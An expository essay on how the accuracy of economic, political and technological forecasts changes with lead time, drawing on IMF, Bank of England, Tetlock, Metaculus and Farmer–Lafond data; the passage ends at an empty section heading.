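The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts up to five years ahead. *An Analysis of the Forecasting Performance of the World Economic Outlook* (2018) reports the errors in the IMF's forecasts of world growth from 1995 to 2016. The typical error was 0.30 percentage points for forecasts made in the autumn of the year being forecast and 0.54 for those made that spring. For forecasts made the year before, it was 1.24 in autumn and 1.51 in spring. It stayed at about 1.60 for forecasts two to five years ahead.

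The errors stop growing because world growth, like the weather, stays within a fairly stable range. Squared errors were 40% lower for forecasts from the previous autumn than for the long-range ones, but only 11% lower for those from the previous spring. A five-year forecast of the growth *rate* is about as accurate as a two-year one. Forecasts of the economy's size are less accurate further ahead, because each year's error in growth carries over into the next year's level.

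### Recessions

Forecasts are least accurate when the economy shifts between growth and recession. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. They counted a recession as missed if the forecast predicted growth.

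| Date of the Consensus forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recessions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 33 | 0.4 |

The IMF did no better, missing 147 recessions in April of the year before and 40 in October of the recession year.

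The first row mostly reflects a short forecasting horizon rather than incompetence. Output fell in 12% of the years in the sample. A forecaster who knows nothing special about next year should predict close to average growth, which is positive, and so will miss almost every recession. A single growth figure is a poor way to warn of an event that is unlikely in any given year, but the same forecaster could give a 12% chance of recession and be well calibrated.

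The errors in the later rows are harder to excuse, because forecasters had noticed that something was wrong. By October of the year before, they had lowered their predictions in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. An and colleagues consider whether forecasters lack information or have more to lose from a false alarm than to gain from a correct one. Forecasters also underestimated booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence for a lack of information.

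Forecasters also predict recessions that don't happen. Cowen, an economist and columnist, recalls a poll in which 85% of economists wrongly predicted an American recession for 2023. Even the recent past can be unclear. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to the economist Ryan Boyle, American output appeared to shrink in the first two quarters of 2022, the textbook sign of a recession, until revised data showed growth in one of them.

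Partly because turning points are hard to time, researchers have moved towards estimating the probability of a downturn (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025, *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*).

### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

The years after 2020 tested forecasters under unusually rapid change. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the typical errors of its inflation forecasts before and after the pandemic:

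| Lead time | 2015–19, percentage points | 2022–25, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One year | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Two years | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 4.8 |

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. Bank staff attribute about half of that error to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. They find it harder to explain why inflation then stayed high for so long.

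But competing forecasts did badly too. Over 2015–25, a simple model that used only past inflation had errors 3.2 times as large as the Bank's for the current quarter, 1.2 times as large at one year, and equally large at two and three years. The Bank's forecasts therefore had a skill of about 0.9 for the current quarter, 0.3 at one year and zero at two and three years. The one-year figure is rough because a single decade contains few separate one-year episodes. The results for GDP growth were similar. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common baselines.

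Knowles and Patel found that forecast errors at New Zealand's central bank rose sharply between February 2020 and August 2022, and that private forecasters also made large errors.

Upheaval can therefore make forecasts much less accurate without removing their skill, because it makes the baseline less accurate too. Large errors alone do not establish that AI changes too fast to forecast, because they do not show whether a simple baseline would have done better.

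Goodhart and Pradhan (2025), in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two‐Year) Forecasting*, argue that many of the failings some critics blame on the pandemic were already present in earlier years. They add that a central bank's two-year inflation forecast should usually be close to its target, since the bank sets interest rates to bring inflation there. This makes forecasting skill harder to measure. If the policy worked perfectly, inflation would miss the target only because of surprises, and even the best two-year forecast would be no more accurate than the target itself.

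### Honest ranges for decades ahead

Forecasters who cannot forecast better than the average may still know how far outcomes tend to differ from it. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested this with 136 series from up to 18 countries, each covering roughly 150 years. The series measured ten variables, including inflation, interest rates, population growth and growth in output per person.

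They gave each of six simple models the first 48 years of a series. The model then had to state a range that would contain the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years with a probability of 68%. They moved forward a year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. For four of the models, the table shows how often the outcome fell within the range, as a median across the series:

| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
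|---|---|---|---|
| *Variables with a fairly stable average, such as growth and inflation* | | | |
| Historical average, years treated as independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Historical average, allowing for slow swings | 64% | 58% | 49% |
| Gradual return to the average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| *Variables that wander, such as interest rates* | | | |
| Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Lunsford and West judge the best models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none of them at 50. The results vary widely around the medians. For the random walk at 25 years, the middle half of the results ranged from 39% to 84%.

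The first two models in the table both use the historical average as their central forecast, so neither improves on it. But the second model's ranges at 10 years are much more realistic. The first model's ranges are too narrow because it assumes that good and bad years cancel out quickly, when they actually cluster.

In Lunsford and West's median estimate, 62% of inflation's deviation from its average carries over to the next year. A ten-year average of such a series has a standard deviation about 1.8 times as large as it would if the years were independent. A 68% range that ignored this persistence would contain the outcome only about 41% of the time.

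A range that reflects the full uncertainty is useful if it is narrow enough to rule something out. If the 68% range for average growth over the next decade is 1% to 3%, a finance ministry can check whether its pension plan survives 1% growth without knowing which years will be bad. The ranges must be wider for quantities that behave like a random walk. For variables such as interest rates, the random-walk model's 25-year ranges were typically 6.5 times as wide as those of the model that treats years as independent, and may be too wide to help with many decisions.

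Evidence is also scarcer at long lead times. Lunsford and West's models needed the first 48 years of each series to get started, which leaves room for at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods or two 50-year periods. Wars and financial crises hit many countries at once, so the 136 series are not 136 independent tests. The US Social Security Administration nevertheless projects several economic variables 75 years ahead. Most measures of AI progress do not even have 48 years of data.

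### A slower variable: population

Population growth changes more slowly than most economic quantities. In Lunsford and West's median estimates, 81% of a deviation from average population growth remains a year later, compared with 24% for growth in output per person. If each simply returned to its average at that rate, the formula in the first section would give a skill one year ahead of 0.66 for population growth and 0.06 for growth in output per person. Skill for population growth would stay above 0.10 for five years. The typical error in forecasting population growth would be 59% of its normal variation at one year, 75% at two years, 94% at five and 99% at ten.

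Those figures are for a forecaster who looks only at past growth rates. Demographers can do better because they also know how many people there are at each age. They move each group forward a year, subtract expected deaths, and add expected births and net migration. Everyone who will be 30 in 2050 was born by 2020, so only deaths and migration can still change their number.

Total population is also easier to forecast than its growth rate, because each year's change is small compared with the number of people already alive. If a forecaster overestimates growth by 0.3 percentage points every year, the projected population is about 3% too high after ten years and 6% too high after twenty. The error is much larger for young children because their births have to be forecast too, so a projection for 2050 could be close for the number of pensioners but badly wrong for schoolchildren.

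## How fast does judgment about world events lose accuracy?

Forecasts of world politics lose accuracy at very different speeds depending on the question. In a 25-year test, specialists could still tell at the longest lead time which countries were likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but forecasts of border changes had lost most of their advantage over the base rate (the share of all such cases in which the event happens). Nuclear status and borders both change slowly. For faster events, such as elections and policy changes, most of the evidence stops at about five years, and no data supports the popular claim that political forecasting is futile beyond that point.

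### Where the five-year limit comes from

The claim goes back to Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project. Tetlock held his first forecasting tournament in 1984, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*. He asked specialists for probabilities on questions about some 60 countries. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of a government's budget. The specialists also answered questions about countries outside their field, which let him compare experts with well-informed outsiders.

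Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went back to the results that Tetlock published in 2005. Short-term forecasts there looked one or two years ahead, and long-term forecasts mostly three to five. The table converts the scores that Muehlhauser quotes into more familiar units:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasts predicted |
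|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outsiders, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outsiders, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

At the longer lead times, experts predicted about a fifth less of the variation, and their calibration hardly changed. Outsiders' accuracy fell even less. Yet Tetlock and Gardner wrote in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser accepts that accuracy fell toward chance, but the claim had led him to expect a much larger drop.

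The 2005 results also included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the rest had not yet come due. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) correct the popular version themselves, writing that the project had no direct data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years.

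More seriously, the experts had trouble beating base rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. So although their horizon was longer than five years relative to random guessing, they may have had little skill to lose relative to base rates on those questions, even at one year.

### Accuracy over a single year

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, produced forecasts for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Most covered only the next one to six months. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's fourth-year report that shows how accuracy changed with lead time.

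The chart measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants scored close to 0.5. "Superforecasters", whom the project had picked for their accuracy, scored well above 0.5 and did about as well at 375 days as at 125. Just before questions closed, both groups were almost always right.

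So on the same questions, ordinary participants had a horizon of about a year, while the superforecasters' horizon was beyond the end of the chart. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy after that, but it ends too early to show whether that happened.

Part of the improvement in accuracy as a question nears its deadline may come from the shorter time left, rather than from better foresight. Suppose a question asks whether a government will fall within 12 months, and the risk is a steady 2% a month. A forecaster who knows only this starts at 22%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.17. If the government is still standing after 11 months, the forecaster says 2%, and the expected score is 0.02. The score improves because 11 months of risk have passed, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the final month.

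### How the choice of questions can hide decay

Public forecasting websites have far more data, though most of it also covers short lead times. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analyzed forecasts from Metaculus, where moderators settle each question, and PredictionBook, where any user can. Hobbyists on both sites compete for a good record instead of money. The PredictionBook data contained about 44,000 forecasts. For Metaculus, niplav first used a condensed public dataset and later the full one, which had about 229,000 forecasts on 916 questions. On PredictionBook and in the first Metaculus dataset, fewer than a quarter of the forecasts had lead times of more than a year.

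Across all the pooled forecasts, lead time looked almost irrelevant to accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.08 in the full Metaculus data and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where forecasts made further ahead were very slightly better. niplav then scored each question as a whole and compared questions that settled slowly with those that settled quickly. The correlations were 0.02 on Metaculus, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.05 on PredictionBook.

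Clear decay appeared only in comparisons of earlier and later forecasts on the same question. In these comparisons, the average correlation on Metaculus was 0.19, and each extra month of lead time added about 0.08 to the Brier score. On PredictionBook, each extra month added about 0.07 on questions with at least ten forecasts. These straight-line estimates can't hold for long, because they soon imply impossible Brier scores above 1.

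The comparisons disagree because people ask different questions about the near and the distant future. As niplav suggests, many popular long-range questions concern things such as population or climate, which are easier to forecast than markets or elections. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

| | One month ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on close elections | 0.18 | 0.24 |
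| Brier score on whether a stable government survives | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of forecasts about close elections | 90% | 20% |
| Average Brier score of all forecasts | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Forecasts of both kinds get worse with lead time, but average accuracy rises because most year-ahead forecasts are about the easy kind. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids it, but has the same shrinking-window problem as the example of the falling government.

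The same data also gave very different horizons depending on the type of curve fitted to them. niplav used curves that approach a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and took the horizon to be the lead time at which they reached 0.24. On the full Metaculus data, one type of curve gave a horizon of 638 days and another gave 111. On PredictionBook, the same two types gave 18 years and less than a day. Both curves assume that forecasts decay to the level of guessing, so they would yield a horizon even if the data contained none. Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline. If only 30% of questions resolve as "yes", someone who always says 30% scores 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

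### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Old books and reports contain many forecasts for 10 or 20 years ahead whose outcomes are now known. Muehlhauser tried grading them to get long-range data quickly, but learned very little.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of accuracy. Another from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that excelled at intelligence tests but could do nothing else would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

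Most old forecasts also lacked probabilities, which makes them hard to score. If half of someone's predictions came true, we can't tell whether the forecaster was 50% sure of each, which would be a good result, or 90% sure, which would be a terrible one. Words such as "likely" don't solve the problem because people interpret them differently. According to Asterisk, when the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 NATO analysts to translate such phrases into numbers, their answers for "probable" ranged from 30% to 80%.

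A third obstacle is the lack of a baseline. Nobody had asked a group of ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, or recorded the forecasts that extending past trends would have produced, so a high success rate may only mean the forecasts were easy. Many forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but it had a further problem because it treated every forecast as a prediction of *when* something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

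These problems make it hard to judge long-range forecasting from a list of old predictions, whether the list is of successes or failures.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A small side exercise in Tetlock's project avoided most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities for precisely worded events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts.

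Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, based on their answers about their own work. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession. The others were also highly educated professionals, so the specialists are compared with generalists, not with the public.

Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 possible border changes were, whether through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 0.1. That scale is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all answers were zero.

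On nuclear weapons, experts averaged a Brier score of 0.034 over the three lead times, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and the experts did better because they separated likely cases from unlikely ones more accurately. On the 25-year questions, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 0.71 to 0.75, while the other forecasters gave 0.51 to 0.54. All three countries went on to test weapons and declare themselves nuclear powers. The experts also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, including Iraq (0.37 against 0.49) and Saudi Arabia (0.06 against 0.14). Their largest error was giving 0.52 to Iran, which also stayed non-nuclear.

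Expertise gave no advantage on questions about borders. Specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Error grew 2.5 times as fast with how far ahead the forecasts looked as it did on questions about nuclear weapons.

| Question and lead time | Share of cases that changed | Brier score for always stating that share | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
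| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

### How much of the decline is real

The rise in these scores exaggerates how much accuracy the forecasters lost. Each question was whether an event would happen *at any time* before the deadline, so the events became more likely as the deadline moved further away. A forecaster who knows only the exact probability p of an event has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which increases until p reaches one half.

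Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. Its chance of happening within T years is then

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

An event with a constant 1% chance of happening each year has a 5% chance of happening within 5 years, 10% within 10 and 22% within 25. A forecaster who knows this risk perfectly would have an expected Brier score of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.17 at those horizons. The expected error more than triples, even though the forecaster knows as much about the 25th year as about the first. Over 200 years the event becomes 87% likely, and the expected score improves to 0.12. Raw Brier scores for such events therefore can't show how fast judgment decays.

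A fairer test measures skill against the base rate for each lead time, which reflects the rising risk. By this measure, the nuclear experts' skill was about 0.7 at 10 years and 0.5 at 25, and the other forecasters' was about 0.3 and 0.2. On borders, skill was roughly 0.3 at 5 years, 0.4 at 10 and 0.1 at 25. These figures are rough because they come from scores rounded to two decimals, which are too coarse to give a reliable estimate of skill on nuclear weapons at five years.

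Nobody could have known these base rates in 1997, however. A forecaster could have always predicted "no change" without knowing them, and the Brier score for doing so is the share of cases that changed. Against that baseline, the border forecasts had a skill of about 0.4 at 5 years, 0.5 at 10 and 0.3 at 25, so their skill fell much less than it did against the base rates. The nuclear experts' skill at 25 years was about 0.6, slightly higher than against the base rates.

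Error still grew faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. Between 5 and 25 years, the score for stating the base rate rose by 0.08 on both topics, while the forecasters' scores rose by 0.09 on borders but only 0.03 to 0.05 on nuclear weapons. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and colleagues confirm the difference with the AUC, which does not depend on how common the events are. Over the same range, the AUC on nuclear weapons fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for the nuclear experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others, while on borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

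Some of the long-range error came from faulty arithmetic, not from ignorance about the world. If the risk is constant, an event with a 20% chance in 5 years has a 67% chance in 25. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later probabilities by less than constant risk would require, though the nuclear experts came closest to the correct increase. Averaging several people's forecasts also reduced error, especially at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at that range, forecasters disagreed mostly because of random noise, which averaging removes, and not because some had better information.

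Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves beyond 25 years. On the extended curves, border forecasts became no better than 50–50 guessing just after 50 years, while the nuclear experts still did better than that at 100. These results deserve little weight because each curve was fitted to only three lead times and tracks raw Brier scores, which rise even for a forecaster who knows the risk perfectly. Guessing 50% is also a weak baseline when most borders don't change.

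### What skeptics and meliorists can claim

Tetlock and colleagues frame the results as a dispute between radical skeptics and moderate meliorists. The skeptics hold that small accidents can send history down a different path, that nobody can foresee whether it will return, and that any long-range forecasting success is therefore luck. Two forecasters from GeoVane similarly predict in *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* that people will be unable to make accurate long-term predictions repeatedly. The meliorists think that some long-range questions are predictable, and that researchers can find out which ones and who is good at predicting them.

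Unless the result was luck, the meliorists can claim a counterexample to the view that skill is impossible at lead times as long as 25 years. At that range, a group of experts beat the base rate, a forecast of "no change" and well-educated generalists, despite rushed conditions and a crude scale. The experts did not succeed by predicting danger everywhere, since 23% of their forecasts above 50% were false alarms, compared with 45% for the generalists.

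Luck is harder to rule out than the number of forecasts suggests. The statistical tests treat the nuclear questions as 126 cases, but these are the same 21 candidates judged in two years at three lead times. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only Pakistan did at the five-year lead time. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government acting on every expert forecast of 0.3 or more would have caught 82% of five-year events, with false alarms in only 4% of the cases where nothing happened. That 82% is nine of 11 experts giving Pakistan a probability of at least 0.3.

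Skeptics can also object that the questions were easy, since anyone who followed the news could dismiss Sweden or Brazil as a future nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, but they point out that the experts still did better on the hard cases alone, whether these were the three countries that went nuclear, those three plus Iran, or a longer list that included Iraq and Libya. The first test is weak because anyone who gave every suspect a high probability would do well on a list containing only countries that went nuclear. The longer lists are more convincing because they include countries for which high probabilities would have hurt the score.

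The scores also reflect only the one history that occurred. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and the experts' advantage grew slightly. It shrank but didn't disappear when they assumed a wider arms race in the Middle East. In 1997, the experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no such war occurred. If one had occurred by 2007, their average Brier score across their 10-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right to dismiss a rare catastrophe.

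The border results support the skeptics more directly, because specialists had no advantage at any lead time. The rushed conditions are a weak defense for meliorists, since the nuclear experts worked under the same ones. A better defense is that the two subjects differ in how regular their causes are. In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Poast (2023) suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will probably miss something important. Treisman, another commentator, argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them.

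A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs particular materials, equipment and skills, and a reason to defy the pressure against it. Tetlock and colleagues think that a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned much like this, named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries, and estimated that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. No comparable list exists for border changes, since the causes of a secession in Sudan may have little in common with those of a war between Russia and Ukraine.

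This explanation fits the results, but Treisman and Poast offered it after seeing them, and two topics are too few to test it. Still, it is a reason not to assume the 25-year result holds for other subjects. A forecast about AI would need similarly clear requirements to justify the comparison, and many questions about AI concern things that change much faster than borders or nuclear arsenals.

Tetlock and colleagues want skeptics and meliorists to bet on future studies before the results come in. As an illustration, they suppose that skeptics expect experts to have an advantage of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while meliorists expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage of 0.4 would be far outside the skeptics' range, but it pools all three lead times, including five years, and comes from a topic the researchers picked. Tetlock and colleagues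 suggest that each camp nominate difficult questions for the other, and raise the possibility of a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049.

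## Does faster technological progress make forecasts worse?

Faster progress makes forecasts of a technology's cost less accurate in absolute terms, but not relative to how much the cost changes. Among 53 technologies, those whose costs fell fastest also had the most erratic changes from year to year. But their costs fell quickly enough that a forecaster could still predict a very large improvement ten years ahead, though not its exact size. Forecasts of particular inventions have a more mixed record, which depends heavily on how strictly researchers grade them.

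### A trend forecast that includes its own error

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it holds that a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) turns this into a forecasting method that also gives the likely size of the error.

They work with the logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage decline into a straight line. Each year the log cost changes by a trend, μ, plus a random shock of typical size K. A μ of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10% a year. The shocks are permanent, so a year of bad luck raises the cost in every later year as well. To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and assume that costs will keep changing at that rate. At a lead time of τ years, the variance of the error is

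K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, since each year adds a new one with variance K². The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. The forecaster estimates the trend by averaging m noisy past changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any error in this yearly rate is repeated in every year of the forecast, so the total error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². The misjudged trend adds more variance than future shocks once the lead time exceeds m. With five past changes and a lead time of 20 years, it accounts for four fifths of the variance.

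This formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice, a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so good and bad years cancelled out less than they would if shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by carrying a share θ of each year's new shock into the next year's change. At θ = 0.63, the value that best fit their observed errors, the variance is nearly twice as large at long lead times.

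### How well the formula worked

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. These ranged from milk and polyester to solar modules and DNA sequencing. For each year in each record, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year. This gave 6,391 hindcasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

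Errors for milk and transistors differ too much in size to compare directly, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the typical size of that technology's recent shocks. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should grow along a single curve for all technologies. With θ at 0.63, the predicted curve was close to the real errors at nearly every lead time, though slightly too low at one and two years. The spread of the errors also matched the model's prediction. In about one in five simulations of the model, the errors differed from the expected distribution at least as much as the real errors did.

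The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to produce it. Estimating θ directly from the cost records gave about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. They point out that records this short give poor estimates of θ. The higher value they chose may also compensate for errors with other causes, such as changes in the trends.

The evidence is also thin at the longest lead times. Based on the lengths of their records, only nine of the 53 technologies allow any 20-year hindcasts, and American milk provides 54 of the 121 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond found much the same overall pattern when they gave each technology equal weight.

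A further test suggests that the trends were stable. As Farmer and Lafond raised m from 4 to 16 years, errors kept shrinking by about as much as the model predicted. If trends had often changed, forecasts based on longer records would eventually have gotten worse, because the older data would have been misleading.

### Fast and slow technologies

Transistors and acrylic fiber illustrate how the speed of progress affects a forecast. If a forecaster uses ten past yearly changes to predict the log cost ten years ahead, knows K exactly and ignores the correction for θ, the typical error is K√20.

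| | Transistors | Acrylic fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, μ | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Typical yearly shock, K | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Expected fall in cost over ten years | by a factor of 148 | by a factor of 2.7 |
| Typical error | a factor of 2.9 | a factor of 1.3 |
| Typical error with θ = 0.63 | a factor of 4.2 | a factor of 1.4 |

The transistor forecast is much less accurate than the one for acrylic fiber. A buyer who needs to know the price to within 50% can rely only on the acrylic fiber forecast. But a threefold error hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether transistors will become vastly cheaper.

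The same pattern holds across the sample. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship between speed and noise:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

The line explains 87% of the variation in K. The table uses it to compare three speeds, again with ten past changes and a lead time of ten years:

| Yearly fall in log cost | K on the fitted line | Expected improvement | Typical error | Expected change divided by typical error, in logs |
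|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 2.7 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 148 times | 6.0 times | 2.8 |

Forecast errors grow with the speed of technological progress, but the expected improvement grows more. For the slowest-improving technology, a typical error is nearly as large as the expected improvement.

Farmer and Lafond don't know why faster progress is noisier. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast progress amplifies fluctuations. The line depends heavily on DNA sequencing, hard drives, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The log cost of these five technologies fell by at least 0.36 a year, while no other technology in the sample exceeded about 0.12.

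If the pattern extends to AI, rapid progress would make its trends unforecastable only if they were also unusually erratic for their speed.

### Why this model has no horizon

The expected change grows in proportion to τ. Dividing it by the typical error gives

|μ|τ / (K√(τ + τ²/m))

This ratio rises with lead time and levels off at |μ|√m/K. With ten past changes, the ratio for transistors is 2.0 at one year and 4.7 at ten years, and it never exceeds 6.6. For acrylic fiber, the figures are 1.6, 3.7 and 5.3. One bad year can easily hide the trend in next year's price, but it is unlikely to outweigh ten years of decline. In this model, a longer lead time never makes the direction of change unpredictable.

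Comparing the trend forecast with a no-change forecast gives a stranger result. As in the first section, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of K²τ + μ²τ². The trend forecast therefore wins whenever

μ² > K²/m

This condition does not depend on lead time, so the horizon against a no-change baseline is either infinite or zero. Which one it is depends on whether the trend is large enough relative to the noise in the data used to estimate it. With ten past changes, transistors and acrylic fiber both meet the condition easily, but a technology with a trend of −0.02 and shocks of 0.10 would not. For that technology, predicting no change would be more accurate at every lead time.

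The infinite horizon follows from the assumption that μ never changes. If the trend itself instead takes a random step of typical size q each year, the error from these steps grows faster than the expected change and overtakes it after about 3(μ/q)² years. That is 75 years if a typical step is a fifth of the trend, and 27 years if it is a third. Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of errors growing this fast, even when they included lead times of up to 73 years. But only six of the technologies have records long enough to test lead times beyond 20 years, and only milk has a record long enough to go beyond 34.

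### What can break a trend

Trends sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data and left them in, so their error estimates allow for breaks about as common and as large as those in the sample. But averages across many technologies are little help in predicting when a particular trend will end. The cost of building coal power plants, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

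Physical limits can also stop a decline in cost that looks steady, and the formula does not account for them. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Plants already capture about a third of the energy in the fuel, so even doubling their efficiency, which would be very difficult, would only halve the fuel cost.

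Splitting a cost into parts can reveal its floor. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the costs of wind and solar power. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. These other costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. A forecaster who extended the trend in the total cost would miss this slowdown. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, and they expect a cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

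The choice of technologies is a more serious problem for the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies without a clear improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power, which got more expensive. They chose them using each technology's complete record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A real forecaster doesn't know which technologies will keep improving. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that are already known to have improved, and probably overstate how well it would work for a promising new one.

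The sources of the data may make this worse. The database draws on published studies of falling costs, and researchers are more likely to write such studies about technologies whose costs fell. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, so those records end before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

The solar forecast in the same paper allows a small test without hindsight. In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. For 2023, their formula gives a central forecast of about 30 cents and a typical range of 15 to 62 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt, or about 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. The range was wide, so this was not a demanding test, but a no-change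 forecast would have been too high by a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.3 for the trend forecast.

### Does production predict costs better than time does?

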